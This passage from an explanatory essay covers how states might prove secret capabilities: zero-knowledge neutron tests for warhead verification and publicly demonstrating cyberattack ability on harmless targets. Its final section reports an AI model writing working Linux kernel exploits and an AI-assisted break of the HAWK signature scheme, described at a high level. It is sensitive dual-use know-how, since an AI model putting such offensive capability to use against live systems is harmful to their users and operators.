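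Both states would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and China could not rule out that one of them had given the US government a copy of the chip's key. The two states could build a chip together and seal it in a room that both guard, but they would then be relying on a trusted third party that they had built themselves.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

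Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects presented to them are real warheads, but the state will not let them see the design. An ordinary X-ray or neutron image would reveal too much of it. Both sides would find it hard to trust a computer that analyzed the image and showed only a green or red light, because either side might have tampered with it.

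*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a measurement that never records the secret. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits a set of detectors behind it. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts form an image. Before the inspection, the state that owns the warhead secretly preloads the detectors with counts that form the negative of this image.

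Suppose there are three detectors and a genuine warhead sends about 200, 700 and 400 neutrons to them. The host preloads them with 800, 300 and 600.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded in secret | 800 | 300 | 600 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 200 | 700 | 400 |
| **Total the inspectors see** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by a fake | 200 | 500 | 400 |
| **Total the inspectors see** | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

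A genuine warhead produces the same total everywhere, a result the inspectors could have predicted without measuring anything. They learn nothing about its design for the same reason that a verifier learns nothing from a record it could have simulated.

Random variation in the neutron counts could still reveal information about the warhead, because a count varies by roughly its square root. If the host preloaded exactly 800, the total in the first detector would vary only by about 14, the square root of 200, and an inspector could work out the 200 from repeated measurements. The preload therefore has to vary randomly too. The total then varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, whatever the warhead's design.

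The host might preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host also presents a reference warhead, which the inspectors might have chosen at random from the missiles on active duty. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes behind which object. If the sets were made to suit two different objects, swapping them would give uneven totals. A cheating host therefore has only a one-half chance of passing each round, and the inspectors can ask for more rounds.

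The first test was a computer simulation. Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe et al., 2016) reported a test with real neutrons on arrangements of metal cubes. The detectors contained droplets suspended in a gel, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and had no electronics in which either side could hide a transmitter. The system could detect when two arrangements differed.

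Neutron images are less effective at distinguishing weapons-grade material from other isotopes of the same element. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian at MIT used high-energy photons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2018), they distinguished stand-in objects containing uranium from fakes that contained lead instead. Their method hides the measurement with a foil whose composition only the host knows. Neither experiment used a real warhead.

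The comparison proves only that two objects match, so the inspectors must also trust the reference. If the host accidentally places a genuine warhead slightly out of line, the totals become uneven and the pattern reveals something about the design.

A state could also use the method in reverse, to deter. It could test a new secret weapon in public and then show that a hundred others match an untested copy, without letting anyone examine them. Two enemies could do this without a third party because each side controls the step that protects it. The host prepares the detectors, and the inspectors toss the coin. But the host has to let the inspectors into the building, and the method works only for physical objects. For software, a hash already shows whether two copies are identical.

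### Attacking something harmless

The simplest alternative is to attack a target that nobody depends on. Carlini and colleagues did this when they could not publish Mythos Preview's best exploits. They gave the model 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. The team published two of these attacks in full because patches had been available for over a year. One of the two took less than a day and cost under $2,000 to produce.

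Old flaws are safe to publish but make a weaker test, because in a few cases the model referred to attacks that others had already published. A target that nobody has attacked before avoids this problem. In July 2026 Anthropic published its attack on the signature scheme HAWK. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards competition the next day. The designers lost years of work, but the public wasn't harmed because no production system used HAWK.

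The holder of a capability and its rival could agree on a target for a test. They might list retired control systems that neither side's grid uses and pick one at random, so that the holder could not have prepared. They would put it on an isolated network, where nobody could mistake the test for an attack, and give the holder a week to open the breakers. If the holder succeeded, the rival would have seen the capability for itself and would not need to trust anyone or understand a proof system.

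The rival would also see how the holder did it. The holder could limit the damage by using a technique it can do without, but the rival might still search its own software for the same kind of mistake. A target that closely resembles the real grid would make the demonstration more convincing, but the rival would also learn more from it. If the target is very different, the rival could decide that its own system is better built. As with solving a famous factoring problem, success would show only the minimum the holder can do.

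A harmless demonstration suits a holder with a general ability, such as a state whose AI model can find new flaws faster than its rival can repair them. That holder can give away one result without losing its ability, and it could also open a random half of its hashes. A state that has found a single flaw in its rival's grid can do neither. If the two sides cannot agree on a referee, a zero-knowledge proof is the only one of these methods that lets the state show the flaw is real without revealing it.
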